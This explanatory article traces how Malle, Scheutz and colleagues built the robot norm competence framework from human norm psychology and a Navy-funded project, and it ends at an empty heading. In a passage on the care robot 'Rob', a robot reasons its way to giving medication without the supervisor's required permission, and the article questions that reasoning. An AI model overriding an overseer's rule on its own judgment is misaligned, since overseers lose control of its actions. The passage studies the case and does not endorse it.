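# How the Robot Norm Competence Framework Grew out of Research on Human Norm Psychology

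## What is a norm, and what would it take to be competent with norms?

The norm competence framework describes what a robot needs to live by the norms of a human community, the rules of conduct that its members follow and expect of one another. Its five components are representing norms, learning them, reasoning with them, acting on them and communicating about them. These components come out of research on people, most of it by one group of collaborators. Three of them led the Navy-funded project behind much of the work: Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University; Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist who directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University; and Selmer Bringsjord, a professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Malle, Scheutz and Paul Bello, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, wrote the paper that defines a norm for the framework. Malle and Scheutz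 also worked with Vasanth Sarathy, a computer scientist at Tufts, and Joseph Austerweil, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, on how a machine could learn norms.

A situation can bring several norms to mind at once. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a phone ringing in a library. Its owner whispers "hold on", leaves the building and takes the call outside in a normal voice. At least three norms are involved: one should answer when somebody calls, one must not talk on the phone in a library, and one may whisper there briefly.

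A robot in the owner's place, perhaps a library assistant that takes calls from its operator, would have to represent the three norms, which means storing them in some form along with the places where they hold. Otherwise it would keep whispering in the car park. It would also have to learn the norms, and the evidence in a library is mixed. Sarathy and colleagues imagine a first-time visitor who sees one reader eating in an armchair, although a sign forbids food, and a youngster running past the stacks. Learning means working out which of these observations reflect the library's norms and which are breaches.

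Reasoning comes in because the norms pull against each other. The robot ought to answer and ought not to talk. The owner of the phone solves this rather neatly: the permission to whisper buys a few seconds, and walking out removes the context in which the ban on talking holds. Then somebody has to carry the solution out before the caller hangs up, even if staying in the chair would be more comfortable, and that is action. Communication is already there in the words "hold on", which let the caller know that an answer is coming. It would also cover an apology to a librarian who looked up, or a request to another reader to take a call outside. (Sarathy and colleagues do not divide the scene in this way themselves, and the whisper plainly belongs to action and communication at once.)

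A much simpler robot, with a microphone and a rule that lowers its volume in quiet rooms, might also whisper in the library and speak up outside without having any norms. Explaining what it lacks requires a definition of a norm.

### The working definition

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do, or not to do, an action A in a context C. The instruction counts as a norm only if enough members of the community meet two conditions:

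(i) they do in fact follow it;

(ii) they demand of one another that each follow it.

The terms are broad. "Action" includes mental acts, omissions and bringing about an outcome, as well as observable behavior. The submitted version of *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* adds that an "instruction" can be a self-instruction that moves a person to act. It sets no figure for how many members are enough.

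Malle and his co-authors call the first condition prevalence and the second normative demand. In the library, prevalence is the share of visitors who keep off the phone, and normative demand is how strongly visitors and staff insist on it. The pairing goes back to the social psychologist Robert Cialdini, who distinguished descriptive norms, which concern what most people do, from injunctive norms, which concern what people approve or disapprove of. The 2019 definition treats his two kinds of norm as two conditions that a single norm must meet.

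The paper also cites two philosophical accounts alongside its definition, without specifying what it draws from each. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose view is summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people prefer to conform to a social norm provided they expect that others will conform and that others think one ought to. The first expectation matches prevalence and the second matches demand. In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors argue that norms serve to make people accountable to one another, so that they can praise and blame each other. They use accountability to distinguish a norm from a mere social practice, and Malle's group uses normative demand for nearly the same purpose.

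There is a difference from Bicchieri, though, and it matters for robots. She places both conditions in the head of the person who conforms. Malle and colleagues place them in the community, and then ask separately what an individual must have in mind. For a norm to exist, people in the community must meet (i) and (ii). For someone to have a norm representation, that person must know that (i) and (ii) hold. For someone to comply with the norm, the person must know this and must also try to follow the instruction because of it. The robot with the volume rule fails at the second step. A tired reader who sits in silence because there is nobody to ring has the representation and still does not comply, in this strict sense, although no observer could tell. ("Know" is probably too strong a word. The same paper allows that people can be wrong about how prevalent a norm is.)

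Sanctions are deliberately left out of the definition. People often criticize or punish those who break a norm, and some theorists have made sanctions part of what a norm is. Malle, Bello and Scheutz reply that one can easily conceive of a community in which some norm has never needed a sanction to sustain it, and that it would still be a norm. The reply seems right, but it leaves demand as the only mark of a norm's force, and a newcomer, human or robot, will find it hard to detect a demand that nobody has ever had occasion to voice.

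Prevalence and demand usually rise and fall together, since people tend to obey what others strongly require, but not always. When a norm is dying out, demand sometimes stays strong after many people have stopped complying. Almost everyone may also follow a weakly demanded norm because doing so benefits them. The 2019 paper proposes, as a first approximation, that demand is a linear function of prevalence and other factors, such as how severe the consequences of a breach are, but it acknowledges that the true relation is unknown. It argues that neither quantity reduces to the other, so an agent that tracked only one of them would misjudge some norms.

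The first condition, prevalence, may not be necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, hunter-gatherers who were starving when he described them. They had norms of reciprocity but went to great lengths to avoid situations where those norms applied. They avoided receiving gifts, and they hunted alone so that nobody could make them share the catch. Hardly anyone could be seen sharing, yet the norm explained much of what they did. If prevalence is measured by how many people share, it was close to zero, and the norm should not have existed. The definition's reference to context could resolve this problem. If the instruction is to share when others are present at the kill, a man who hunts alone has not broken it, and prevalence should be counted only among people in that context. Malle and his co-authors do not discuss the case, but their definition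 needs some such reading to account for it.

The definition does not distinguish moral norms from social ones, so it covers both theft and queuing. It also ties every norm to what a community does and demands. Someone who refuses to lie in a community of habitual liars is acting on a conviction, which may be correct, but not on a norm in this sense. A rule that discriminates against women or a minority is a norm if enough people follow and demand it. A robot could therefore be fully competent with a community's norms and still behave badly by outside standards. The definition does not determine which norms a robot ought to have.

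### Preferences, habits, goals and values

Taking milk in coffee is common, but nobody insists that others take it too, and Malle and colleagues therefore class it as a widespread preference. Lining up to order the coffee is a norm, because people do expect that of each other. Both behaviors are common, so a robot that only counted how often people did each could not tell the norm from the preference, and might treat drinking black coffee as a norm violation.

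The 2019 paper also uses demand to distinguish norms from collective habits. It gives no example of a habit, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives brushing one's teeth in the morning. Following Bicchieri, the encyclopedia uses a different test, and counts this as a habit because people would brush their teeth whether or not they expected others to. The two tests agree about milk but might disagree about brushing teeth, since parents certainly demand it of their children. By the demand test, it therefore starts to look like a norm, at least within families. The answer depends largely on which community one considers, and the definition leaves that to be specified case by case.

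Norms are more closely related to goals. A goal is a state that an agent wants to bring about, and an agent could have goals even if there were no other people. A norm depends on what others do and require, and it often conflicts with what the agent wants. The phone's owner wants to talk to the caller, for example, but doing so would violate the library's norm. Still, norms must connect to goals in some way if they are to guide behavior, and Malle, Bello and Scheutz propose that a norm can give an agent a new goal.

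Values such as fairness, freedom or dignity bear on a large class of actions across many contexts, whereas a norm is an instruction for a particular context. "Be fair" does not tell a newcomer where to stand in a café. The group has not always drawn this boundary in the same place. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), Malle and Scheutz counted abstract values as the top layer of the norm system, above mid-level principles such as politeness to the elderly and concrete rules such as not eating with one's fingers. The 2019 definition of a norm excludes values. One can still accept the earlier idea that concrete rules put values into practice without calling the values themselves norms.

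### Prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions

The three norms in the library scene are of three types. "You should answer" is a prescription, "you must not talk on the phone" is a prohibition, and "you may briefly whisper" is a permission. Philosophers call these deontic types, from the Greek for what is binding. Sarathy and colleagues write a norm of any type in the form

C₁, …, Cₙ ⇒ (¬)D(A₁, …, Aₘ)

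The Cs are conditions in the context, the As are actions or states, and ¬ means "not". D is one of three operators: O for obligatory, F for forbidden, or P for permissible. For example, if the condition is that agent X is in a library, then being quiet is obligatory for X, yelling is forbidden, and reading is permissible.

Prescriptions, permissions and prohibitions affect an agent's planning in different ways. According to Malle, Bello and Scheutz, a prescription sets a goal, with a priority that depends on how strong the demand is. A permission confirms a goal that the agent already has. A prohibition stops the agent from pursuing a goal when the action, or something that follows from it, is banned. *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) explains why this makes prohibitions peculiar. Some beaches permit nudity, so other beaches need an explicit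 rule against it, but no beach permits murder, so none needs a sign forbidding it. Calling to mind every prohibition that applies on a beach would take a long time, and most of them would concern actions that nobody there was considering.

Prescriptions and prohibitions vary in strength. In English, "it is suggested" is a weaker prescription than "it is required", and "it is frowned upon" is a weaker prohibition than "it is forbidden". To represent these degrees, the 2019 paper gives the operator a value on a scale from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed).

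Permissions fit this scheme less well than prescriptions and prohibitions do. At 0.5 on the scale, "permitted" means optional, but as the 2021 paper notes, people are also allowed to do what they must do, so in that sense everything prescribed is permitted too. A bigger problem is that a norm is defined as an instruction that people demand each other follow, and a permission doesn't instruct anyone to do anything. No one in the library insists that others whisper. People might demand that others tolerate whispering, but that would make the permission a prohibition on complaining. When Malle, Austerweil and colleagues restate the definition, they name only two major types of norm, prescriptions and prohibitions, though they continue to study permissions as well. It may be tidier to treat permissions as marking the limits of those two types.

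### Competence rather than moral agency

Malle and Scheutz describe a competence as "a dispositional capacity to deal adequately with certain tasks". An agent has a disposition even when it is not showing it, just as a swimmer on dry land can still swim. One quiet afternoon in a library is therefore weak evidence that a robot is competent with library norms, because competence also depends on what the robot would do if a phone rang, whether its own or someone else's. The word "adequately" implies a standard that is short of perfection and varies with the task.

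Competence with norms involves more tasks than one might think. In an interview with Stacey (2014) for Brown University's news service, Malle said that people normally take moral competence to mean doing the right thing. He added that a competent human needs other capacities, beginning with knowledge of their community's norms and the ability to guide their behavior by them. At that time the group used the wider term "moral competence," which also covered blame and moral vocabulary; the list of components changed several times afterwards. "Norm competence" keeps the same approach but covers only the handling of norms.

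Writers on robot ethics had used a rival term, "moral agency", and argued at length about whether a robot could be a moral agent, proposing embodiment, consciousness, a soul or free will as criteria. Malle and Scheutz object that these criteria raise more questions than they answer. They also find that the usual descriptions of a moral agent, as something that can act according to right and wrong or that others can hold responsible, combine several things: the capacity to decide, the mastery of norms, and whatever justifies others in judging the agent. An agent can have some of these and lack the rest. A robot might judge other people's conduct well but be poor at deciding what to do, or do both well but be unable to explain itself. Capacities can also come in degrees, as they do in children. A care robot may need a different set of capacities from a security robot, so no single standard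 fits every machine.

Malle and Scheutz describe a skeptic who thinks that reasoned choice requires free will, in the sense of a will that prior causes do not determine. They answer that most ordinary people use "free will" to mean only the ability to choose and to carry out intentions without much obstruction. A robot that uses what it knows to pursue its goals would have this ability. It would also need to learn from blame, since blaming a machine has no effect if the machine cannot change its next choice.

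Malle and Scheutz think few people would deny that a robot acted morally if it reliably kept others from pain by attending carefully to their states. The theologian Michael LaChat had argued that a moral robot must have empathy and feel the pain of others. But a person who feels another's pain and still acts cruelly has acted wrongly, so the feeling cannot be what makes conduct moral.

Both answers deliberately appeal to what ordinary people would accept. Malle and Scheutz say they are listing the capacities people expect of one another, and they don't claim to have found "true" moral competence. A philosopher who thinks responsibility requires consciousness will not be persuaded by the fact that most people would overlook its absence. But the list is more useful than that dispute to someone deciding what to build into a care robot, because engineers can try to build each capacity and psychologists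 can test it.

Agency does come back, as something that people ascribe to a robot. Malle and Scheutz expect people to treat a robot as a moral agent, with some rights and obligations and as a fit target of blame, if they perceive it to have a system of norms and at least one of the other capacities. That perception can be wrong. Visitors to the library could easily think that the robot with the volume rule respects silence, and would discover their mistake only when they asked it why it had whispered.

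## How did moral psychologists and roboticists come to work together on norms?

Part of the research behind the framework began in formal logic, without any psychology. Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello, all then at Rensselaer, wanted people to know in advance that robots would behave ethically in hospitals and on battlefields, where one wrong action could kill somebody. In their 2006 paper, *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, they proposed that a robot should perform only actions that it can prove to be permissible.

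### Ethics by proof

Under their method, people first choose an ethical code. It might be utilitarian or Kantian, or it might be a hospital's own list of required and forbidden procedures. Logicians then translate the code into formulas, Φ_C. They add formulas that describe the robot's workplace, Φ_D, such as the floor plan of the hospital, and a set of general truths about time, events and actions, Ω. The robot reasons from all of these together:

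Φ_D ∪ Φ_C ∪ Ω

Each meaningful action needs a proof from these formulas that it is at least permissible. If the method works, the robot takes only permissible actions and performs every obligatory one, except where the available actions tie or conflict. Where the logic can't settle a case, a human overseer joins the reasoning, so Bringsjord and his colleagues chose a style of proof that resembles ordinary argument, in which one supposes something and works out what follows. Many automatic theorem provers use a different technique, whose proofs hardly anyone can read.

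They wanted proofs mainly so that robots could be trusted. A robot that has passed every test may still fail the next one. A valid proof holds in every case where its formulas are true, but the formulas may be wrong about the hospital. If the code leaves out something any nurse would know, the robot can prove that a harmful act is permissible and then carry it out.

The three also declined to choose between ethical theories. They suggested that overseers might combine them, using a utilitarian rule for painkiller doses and a stricter rule of duty for mercy killing. Nurses' and patients' actual expectations of one another become part of the robot's reasoning only if someone writes them into the code.

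### The plea for human data

Seven years later, two of the three made a rather different request. In *On How to Build a Moral Machine*, Bello and Bringsjord (2013) pleaded with researchers in machine ethics to constrain their theories by the data on human moral cognition. They began by noting that philosophers, themselves included, had not agreed about free will, what a person is, or who counts as a moral agent or as someone an agent can wrong, yet a machine that makes moral judgments needs these concepts. They expected no agreement, and they held out no hope for a machine that could always do the right thing by some general ethical theory and also explain itself in a way a human partner would understand.

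Their tentative solution was to study folk concepts, the everyday ideas of self, cause and responsibility behind people's moral intuitions, and to ask how these ideas depend on how the human mind works. They wanted to start from people's actual minds rather than from the ideally rational agent that much of philosophical ethics assumes.

They tried this out on one case, people's differing intuitions about the self and causal responsibility. They hypothesized that much of the variation comes from mindreading, which is the ability to work out what others think and want, and from the way the mind organizes its concepts. They took a computer model of mindreading that Bello and others had published in 2007 and added constraints from a psychological theory about how distance from an event changes the way people conceive of it. They called the results initial. Even a model that fully reproduced the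 variation in people's intuitions would not show that a robot ought to share those intuitions.

The philosopher Derek Leben argues in *Ethics for Robots* that human moral psychology evolved to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms. He thinks engineers should solve that problem directly, taking relevant lessons from psychology without simulating it. His own solution draws on John Rawls and arrives at the Maximin principle, which favors the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

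Leben's objection is strong for a self-driving car that must choose between two collisions, because a car that copied human judgment might also copy human prejudice. It is much weaker for the norms of a library or a café. A robot can't work out from a theory of cooperation where a café's customers form their line; it has to learn that from them. Even a robot that used Maximin to reach its verdicts would have to explain them to people who talk about intentions and excuses. The plea is therefore stronger as an argument about learning and explaining norms than about which actions are right.

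### A theory of blame and a working robot

By the time of the plea, Bello could act on it, because he directed the program in computational cognitive science and AI at the Office of Naval Research, which funds much of the US Navy's outside science. His slides for a European conference, *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, laid out a research vision in response to a new Defense Department directive on autonomy in weapons. He complained that existing work offered only "point solutions," because researchers had formalized regulations, rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict without producing a system that had anything like general moral competence or common sense. His complaint seems to apply to at least one obvious use of the method he had helped devise in 2006. He now wanted moral psychologists, neuroscientists, developmental psychologists and experimental philosophers to shape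 the design of future systems.

One slide showed a diagram that Bertram Malle had supplied, which linked blame to beliefs, desires, intentions and obligations, to reasoning about what might have happened otherwise, and to negligence. According to EUCog's summary of *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, Bello told the audience that a system needs a model of blame to understand what others think of its choices.

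Malle had spent most of his career on the material for such a model. He took his doctorate at Stanford in 1995, taught at the University of Oregon and moved to Brown in 2008. Brown lists his subjects as intentionality, mental state inference, the explanation of behavior, blame, guilt and norms. These subjects are connected. To decide whether to blame a man who knocked over a vase, people ask whether he meant to, why he did it and whether he should have been more careful. Only the last question mentions a norm directly, but the other two arise because there is a norm against breaking other people's vases.

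Matthias Scheutz contributed a way to test such ideas on a robot. His laboratory, the Tufts HRI Lab, had built DIARC, a control architecture that connects a robot's perception, language, reasoning and movement. The lab chose it for the joint project because a moral agent has to deal with objects, speech, gestures and other people's stated goals and reasons, often at the same time. A theory of blame implemented in a robot therefore has to run in parallel with components such as a speech recognizer.

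The laboratory was also studying how people respond when a robot objects. In 2014 Gordon Briggs and Scheutz published a study of how a robot's displays of protest and distress affect human behavior, and in a second study that year they and two colleagues asked whether the robot's appearance changes people's reactions. These experiments are more informative about people than about robots, because a robot can play a scripted protest without having a norm behind it, just as the robot with the volume rule had none. But they bear on whether it is worth giving a robot actual norms. In 2015 Briggs and Scheutz wrote about mechanisms by which a robot could appropriately reject an instruction.

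Another paper from the laboratory, *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, cites Alan Turing's list of things that skeptics thought no machine could do, which includes falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and telling right from wrong. The paper describes the last of these as having the greatest consequences for society, because robots were moving into military, medical and care work.

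### The project of 2014

In 2014 the Department of Defense, through the Office of Naval Research, funded a project called *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots* under its Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI). The team came from Tufts, Brown, Rensselaer, Georgetown and Yale, with Scheutz as principal investigator and Malle and Bringsjord as co-principal investigators. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014) lists the others: Naveen Govindarajulu, a postdoctoral researcher working with Bringsjord; Mei Si, who models emotions by computer; and two consultants, John Mikhail of Georgetown and Joshua Knobe of Yale.

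Bello, who had worked on robot ethics as a logician, directed Malle and Scheutz's award as program officer. He had published the plea with Bringsjord only a year earlier, which probably helps explain why the project's plan resembles the plea so closely. He later moved to the Naval Research Laboratory and wrote the 2019 paper with Malle and Scheutz.

Tufts University's *Teaching robots right from wrong* (2014) describes the team's plan. They would first isolate the essential elements of human moral competence through theory and experiment, then develop formal models of human moral reasoning that can be verified, and then build corresponding mechanisms into a robot architecture. Scheutz wanted the finished architecture to let a robot override its own planned actions on moral grounds. Experimenters would then present robots with dilemmas and see whether people accepted the robots' decisions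 and explanations. The plan started with people because, Malle said, designing a morally competent robot first requires understanding how moral competence works in humans.

He had already begun his own part. He told Stacey that his laboratory had searched thesauruses, systems of basic English and everyday conversation for moral words, and was working out how the words form a hierarchy so that a computer could store them efficiently. The laboratory was also starting to formalize its theory of blame and to study when and why people voice criticism, such as when a friend has stolen a shirt from a department store. Once there was a prototype, he planned to ask whether people trusted its judgments, found its explanations convincing and would leave a loved one in its care.

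Malle expected the result to be a distributed network of processes for perception, norm representation, learning, decision-making and communication, not an algorithm in the sense of one formula that captures everything. He called it a grave mistake to look for a single moral module in a person or to build one in a robot. The project began with this assumption, and the practice of dividing competence into components depends on it.

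### The hierarchy and the wounded Marine

Bringsjord's part of the plan was closer to the 2006 work, with one large change. A robot that had to find a full proof before every movement would be slow, so the team planned a hierarchy of reasoning systems in which the lowest level would handle most decisions.

The lowest and fastest level only flags situations that are ethically charged. The team modeled it on UIMA, the software framework behind Watson, the IBM system that won *Jeopardy!*. The next level combines deduction with analogy, so the robot can reason from both rules and similar cases. The levels above that are progressively more deliberate and more expressive. They use logics that combine operators for notions such as belief, intention and obligation, which ordinary logic handles badly. For example, if a medic knows that a Marine is hurt, and the Marine is the colonel's son, it doesn't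 follow that the medic knows the colonel's son is hurt. One language system turns what people say in English into formulas, and another turns the robot's proofs into explanations that people can follow. The team promised to release most of this as open source.

Both universities illustrated the need for it with the same story. A robot medic on a battlefield has orders to carry urgently needed medication to a field hospital. On the way it meets a Marine with a broken thigh bone and must decide whether to stop. If it stops, it finds that the Marine may die from bleeding inside the thigh unless it applies traction, which means pulling the leg straight. This will hurt him badly, so the robot must also decide whether that is permissible.

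Under the plan, the fast check would flag the injured Marine and trigger the slower logics, which would have to determine whether the robot should stop and whether it should apply painful traction. The second question is easier, because hardly anybody would object to traction that saves a life. That case is useful mainly because a robot with a flat rule against causing pain would let the man die. Whether to stop is much harder to decide, because a norm to obey orders conflicts with a norm to help the injured. A sensible answer depends on how strong each norm is in the circumstances, and the story leaves out who is waiting for the medication, how long they can wait, and whether anyone else could reach the Marine.

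Bringsjord concluded that a robot needs to reason for itself, because no finite set of rules written in advance can cover every scenario. Rensselaer's announcement ends this remark with the words "in the world of war", which Tufts's announcement omits. The scientific community had yet to establish what constitutes morality in humans, according to Tufts, while according to Rensselaer it had yet to "mathematize and mechanize" correct moral reasoning. These are different gaps in knowledge, and a psychologist and a logician would approach them differently.

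### Following the grants

Malle and Scheutz acknowledged the moral competence award, number N00014-14-1-0144, in 2015. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2017) acknowledged it along with a second grant, number 14-46-FP-097, from the SIMPLEX program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In 2020 Malle acknowledged both again, as well as a grant from the National Science Foundation.

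DARPA funded narrower work. Its *Teaching Robots “Manners”* (2017) announced the completion of a project on norms that Malle had led at Brown, with researchers from Tufts. It does not mention SIMPLEX, but the people, subject and timing fit the grant. The project aimed to develop a formal theory of norms and networks of norms, test experimentally how the mind represents and activates them, and design algorithms by which machines could learn them. These aims did not include blame, moral vocabulary or battlefield dilemmas. So the shift from moral competence to norm competence, at least in the 2017 papers, coincided with a grant that was about norms alone. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil wrote that a robot must learn, represent, activate and apply norms, and Reza Ghanadan, who managed the work for DARPA, used the same four verbs.

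The acknowledgements cite two more Office of Naval Research grants, N00014-13-1-0269 in the 2014 framework paper and N00014-16-1-2278 in the 2019 paper. It is unclear what either grant was for, but the first list of components came out under the earlier one, not under the moral competence award. The Tufts HRI Lab nevertheless includes Malle and Scheutz's *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014) among the publications of the moral competence project. It also includes papers from 2011 and 2012, before the award existed, so its list doesn't reliably show which papers the award funded.

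### What came of the plans

The psychological part of the plan produced the clearest results. The search for a moral vocabulary led to a study of 32 English verbs of moral criticism, such as "blame", "scold" and "condemn". Brown University's *Moral Psychology* reports that people judged the verbs reliably on about a dozen features, and that the verbs vary along three dimensions: how intense the criticism is, whether the speaker addresses it to the offender or to other people, and how much power and influence it indicates. A robot that used these dimensions could in principle choose a milder word for a small offense. The project also produced the studies of how people hold norms in mind, as well as experiments comparing the moral norms people apply to robots and to humans. One of these experiments won a best-paper award at the main human-robot interaction conference in 2015.

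The formal part also produced results, though not quite the planned ones. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, proposed a way to represent norms that combines the logic of obligation with Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of handling evidence that distinguishes having no evidence from having evenly balanced evidence. Daniel Kasenberg and Scheutz worked on conflicts between norms. In their algorithm, as Malle and colleagues describe it, the agent tries to satisfy as many norms as it can and to minimize the total penalty for its violations, which is larger for stronger norms and longer violations. Bringsjord's logics were to have the robot prove that stopping for the wounded Marine is permissible, whereas a robot using this algorithm would compare the violations involved in stopping and not stopping, and choose the option with the lower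 total penalty.

The Tufts HRI Lab's selected publications include no paper that presents all the levels of the hierarchy working together. The only one that lists Bringsjord as an author is a 2019 paper on engineering virtuous machines. Rensselaer had also announced a demonstration, for an engineering conference in Chicago in May 2014, of one robot that gives in to the desire for revenge and another that resists it. The planned finale was a robot that reasons, reacts and acts ethically while conditions shift and goals conflict. The selected publications don't report that either, but the list is only a selection, so the work may still have been done. A 2019 paper by Malle, Bello and Scheutz suggests why a full demonstration would have been difficult. Artificial agents of the time, they wrote, could classify objects but could not recognize the relations that define a context, such as who is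 doing what to whom and in what role. A robot medic would need to distinguish a wounded Marine from a resting one before it could use rules about applying traction.

DARPA's claims for the norm project also need careful reading. The project made progress on representing and learning norms, but it was still some way from a robot that acts on them. DARPA announced a model of human norms that programmers can code into machines, and an algorithm that lets machines learn norms in unfamiliar situations from human data. In the same announcement, Ghanadan said that nobody yet knew how to build meaningful norm processing into an effective architecture. He told C4ISRNET, a defense technology outlet, that his team had collected data on what people considered normal behavior in certain locations, so that a robot might, for example, keep quiet in a library or a theater.

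The partners continued in different directions. Brown's robotics group entered a competition with a project to teach robots the norms of the community where they work. XPRIZE's *Brown HCRI* describes the method as studying a community's norms, implementing them and then evaluating the robots, the same order as in 2014. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu stayed with machine ethics and made bolder claims for it. *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023), which the two men co-wrote with people who did not all agree with them, reports their view that some machines already are artificial moral agents. Malle and Scheutz had chosen to speak of competence to avoid the question of whether machines are moral agents.

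### The Navy as paymaster

The project's military funding drew comment at once. Tucker (2014), in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*, reported the award in the same week that two roboticists were to debate before the United Nations whether anyone can build morality into a machine. One of them, Noel Sharkey, a longtime critic of armed drones, told Tucker that the project would not produce a moral robot, because that would take moral agency, which requires understanding others and knowing what it means to suffer. He said a robot with rules installed "won't really care" and will follow its designer's idea of ethics.

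Malle and Scheutz could concede most of this, because competence, as they use the word, does not require a robot to care. Sharkey's remark about the designer is more awkward for them. A robot that learns its norms from a community no longer follows the designer's ethics in detail, but the designer still chooses the community, and in this case a navy was paying the designer.

Sharkey also thought that the example of the wounded soldiers was a good one, but he would be deeply troubled if such a system were extended to weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill. Bello answered that even unarmed robots face moral decisions, for instance when a rescue robot must choose whom to evacuate first. He expected the main uses to be in first response, search and rescue, and medicine, but he added that the Navy could not take robots in a theater of war "completely off the table." In his conference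 slides he had said that the department had no foreseeable plan to remove humans from decisions about lethal force. The political scientist Heather Roff pointed out that such a policy gives little protection, since the department could change its directive without asking Congress. A mechanism for weighing norms could also be used in armed machines.

Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech, Sharkey's opponent at the United Nations, believed that robots could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers do, partly because they would follow the rules of engagement exactly. This is an odd defense of the project, because Bringsjord had argued for it on the grounds that rules written in advance will not be enough. Wendell Wallach, who chaired a technology and ethics group at Yale, made an argument closer to Bringsjord's. He said that an operator who can foresee every situation can program the right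 responses, and that a robot needs some ethical reasoning of its own only when it goes where nobody can predict what it will encounter.

Other doubts were about what a robot's morality should contain. Reason's *The Problem of Military Robot Ethics* asked which ethical judgments a robot should make and how it should rank competing moral claims, and suggested that these questions get harder when the military is involved. They are fair questions under the group's definition of a norm, since an army is a community with norms that civilians do not share.

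Much of the group's later work has little to do with war and deals instead with libraries, the care of older adults, touch and consent. An exception is *AI in the Sky* (2017), in which Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Scheutz studied how people judge human and machine decisions about a lethal strike. Scheutz never limited the case for moral competence to civilian robots. In 2017 he spoke at a conference in Rome that was sponsored by the US Air Force's research office, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Technology-Enhanced Warfare* (2017). He argued that both autonomous systems with potentially lethal force and robots in social settings must conform to legal, ethical and moral principles. In his abstract for the university, he wrote that they will otherwise do more harm than good.

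Malle defended moral robots by asking people who found them unnerving to imagine a robot that looks after their ailing mother but knows nothing of politeness, respect or autonomy. If robots are going to have such duties, he said, keeping them amoral would be unethical. Bello argued similarly in his slides that people were already building machines that must handle moral situations, so the useful discussion was about how to build them well. Both men assumed that such robots were coming. Few critics disputed this for care robots, but Christof Heyns, the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, disputed it for weapons when he called for a moratorium.

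## How did the list of components take shape?

In 2014, the year their project began, Malle and Scheutz described what a morally competent robot needs in four different ways. Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, named four components:

1. a system of norms, with the language and concepts needed to communicate about them
2. moral cognition and affect
3. moral decision making and action
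4. moral communication

They meant the list to cover whatever makes people morally competent, and they asked how engineers could build each component into a machine. Norms and the words for them formed a single component, and learning was not on the list.

In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, the next paper in the same conference proceedings, Scheutz and Malle divided the components differently. They began with a "moral core", which contains concepts (such as obligatory, forbidden, norm and violation), the words for them, and knowledge of the usual sanctions. They then added the processes that detect violations and assign blame, planning that takes norms into account, and communication. They called affect "closely associated, though distinct", whereas the companion paper had joined it to cognition.

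This version is closer to a specification for a robot's software. It requires norms in two forms: explicit norms that the robot can cite to justify its actions, and implicit norms that shape those actions as the robot carries them out. It also requires a planner that separates means, ends and side effects, because harming someone on purpose is different from causing harm as an unavoidable byproduct of a legitimate act.

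### Rob and the painkiller

Scheutz and Malle used the case of Rob, a robot that looks after a largely immobile patient at home, to argue for these capacities. Rob has to keep the patient's pain as low as possible and consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication. One morning the patient is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. Rob knows the drug would do no harm, but it can't reach the supervisor because the wireless connection is down.

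Let P mean that Rob has permission, H that the patient is hurting, G that Rob gives the drug, and O "it is obligatory that". Rob's two rules are then

¬P → O¬G

H → OG

Rob ought to give the drug because the patient is hurting, and ought not to because Rob has no permission. As Scheutz and Malle point out, this isn't yet a logical contradiction. It becomes one if we add the Kantian principle that an agent can do whatever it ought to do, since nobody can both give a drug and withhold it.

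They suggest that Rob could use the same principle to escape. It can't get permission, so it has no obligation to get it. Rob may then also drop the rule against giving medication without permission, and it can keep a record of this reasoning to justify itself to the supervisor later. The second step seems too quick, because Kant's principle cancels only duties that an agent can't carry out, and Rob can withhold the drug. The rule ¬P → O¬G therefore still applies, and Rob needs another reason to break it, presumably that the rule exists to protect the patient and in this case protects nobody.

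The list includes communication because Rob would have to answer to a supervisor even after finding a good solution. Scheutz and Malle add that a human carer's choice might also depend on empathy, but they leave empathy and the generation of justifications aside in that paper.

They had begun to build something much more modest. They changed the part of DIARC, the Tufts robot architecture, that carries out sequences of actions. Before each action, the program checks a list of impermissible ones. If the action is on the list, the program looks for a permissible alternative. If it finds none, it calls a moral reasoner, "if present", to decide whether to override the ban. Otherwise the sequence fails. A second change let people forbid states as well as actions. This is often easier, because one can forbid letting a patient become dehydrated without listing every way that might happen. But the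 robot must then work out whether a planned state implies a forbidden one, and that reasoning might never end without some limit. This work dealt mainly with two of the listed capacities, planning and action.

### Two lists for the public

In his interview with Stacey in May 2014, Malle listed four capacities of a competent agent. It knows the community's norms, guides its behavior by them, perceives and evaluates other people's violations, and has a "vocabulary" for communicating about violations, for example to justify an act or apologize for it. He did not include affect, and he treated vocabulary as the means of communication, whereas the conference paper of the same year had grouped it with the norms.

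Scheutz gave a shorter version in the press release when Tufts announced the project. He described moral competence roughly as the ability to "learn, reason with, act upon, and talk about" the laws and conventions on which people tend to agree. Of the four descriptions, only this one lists learning as a separate capacity. The papers of the following year did not adopt this version.

### Five elements, in two orders

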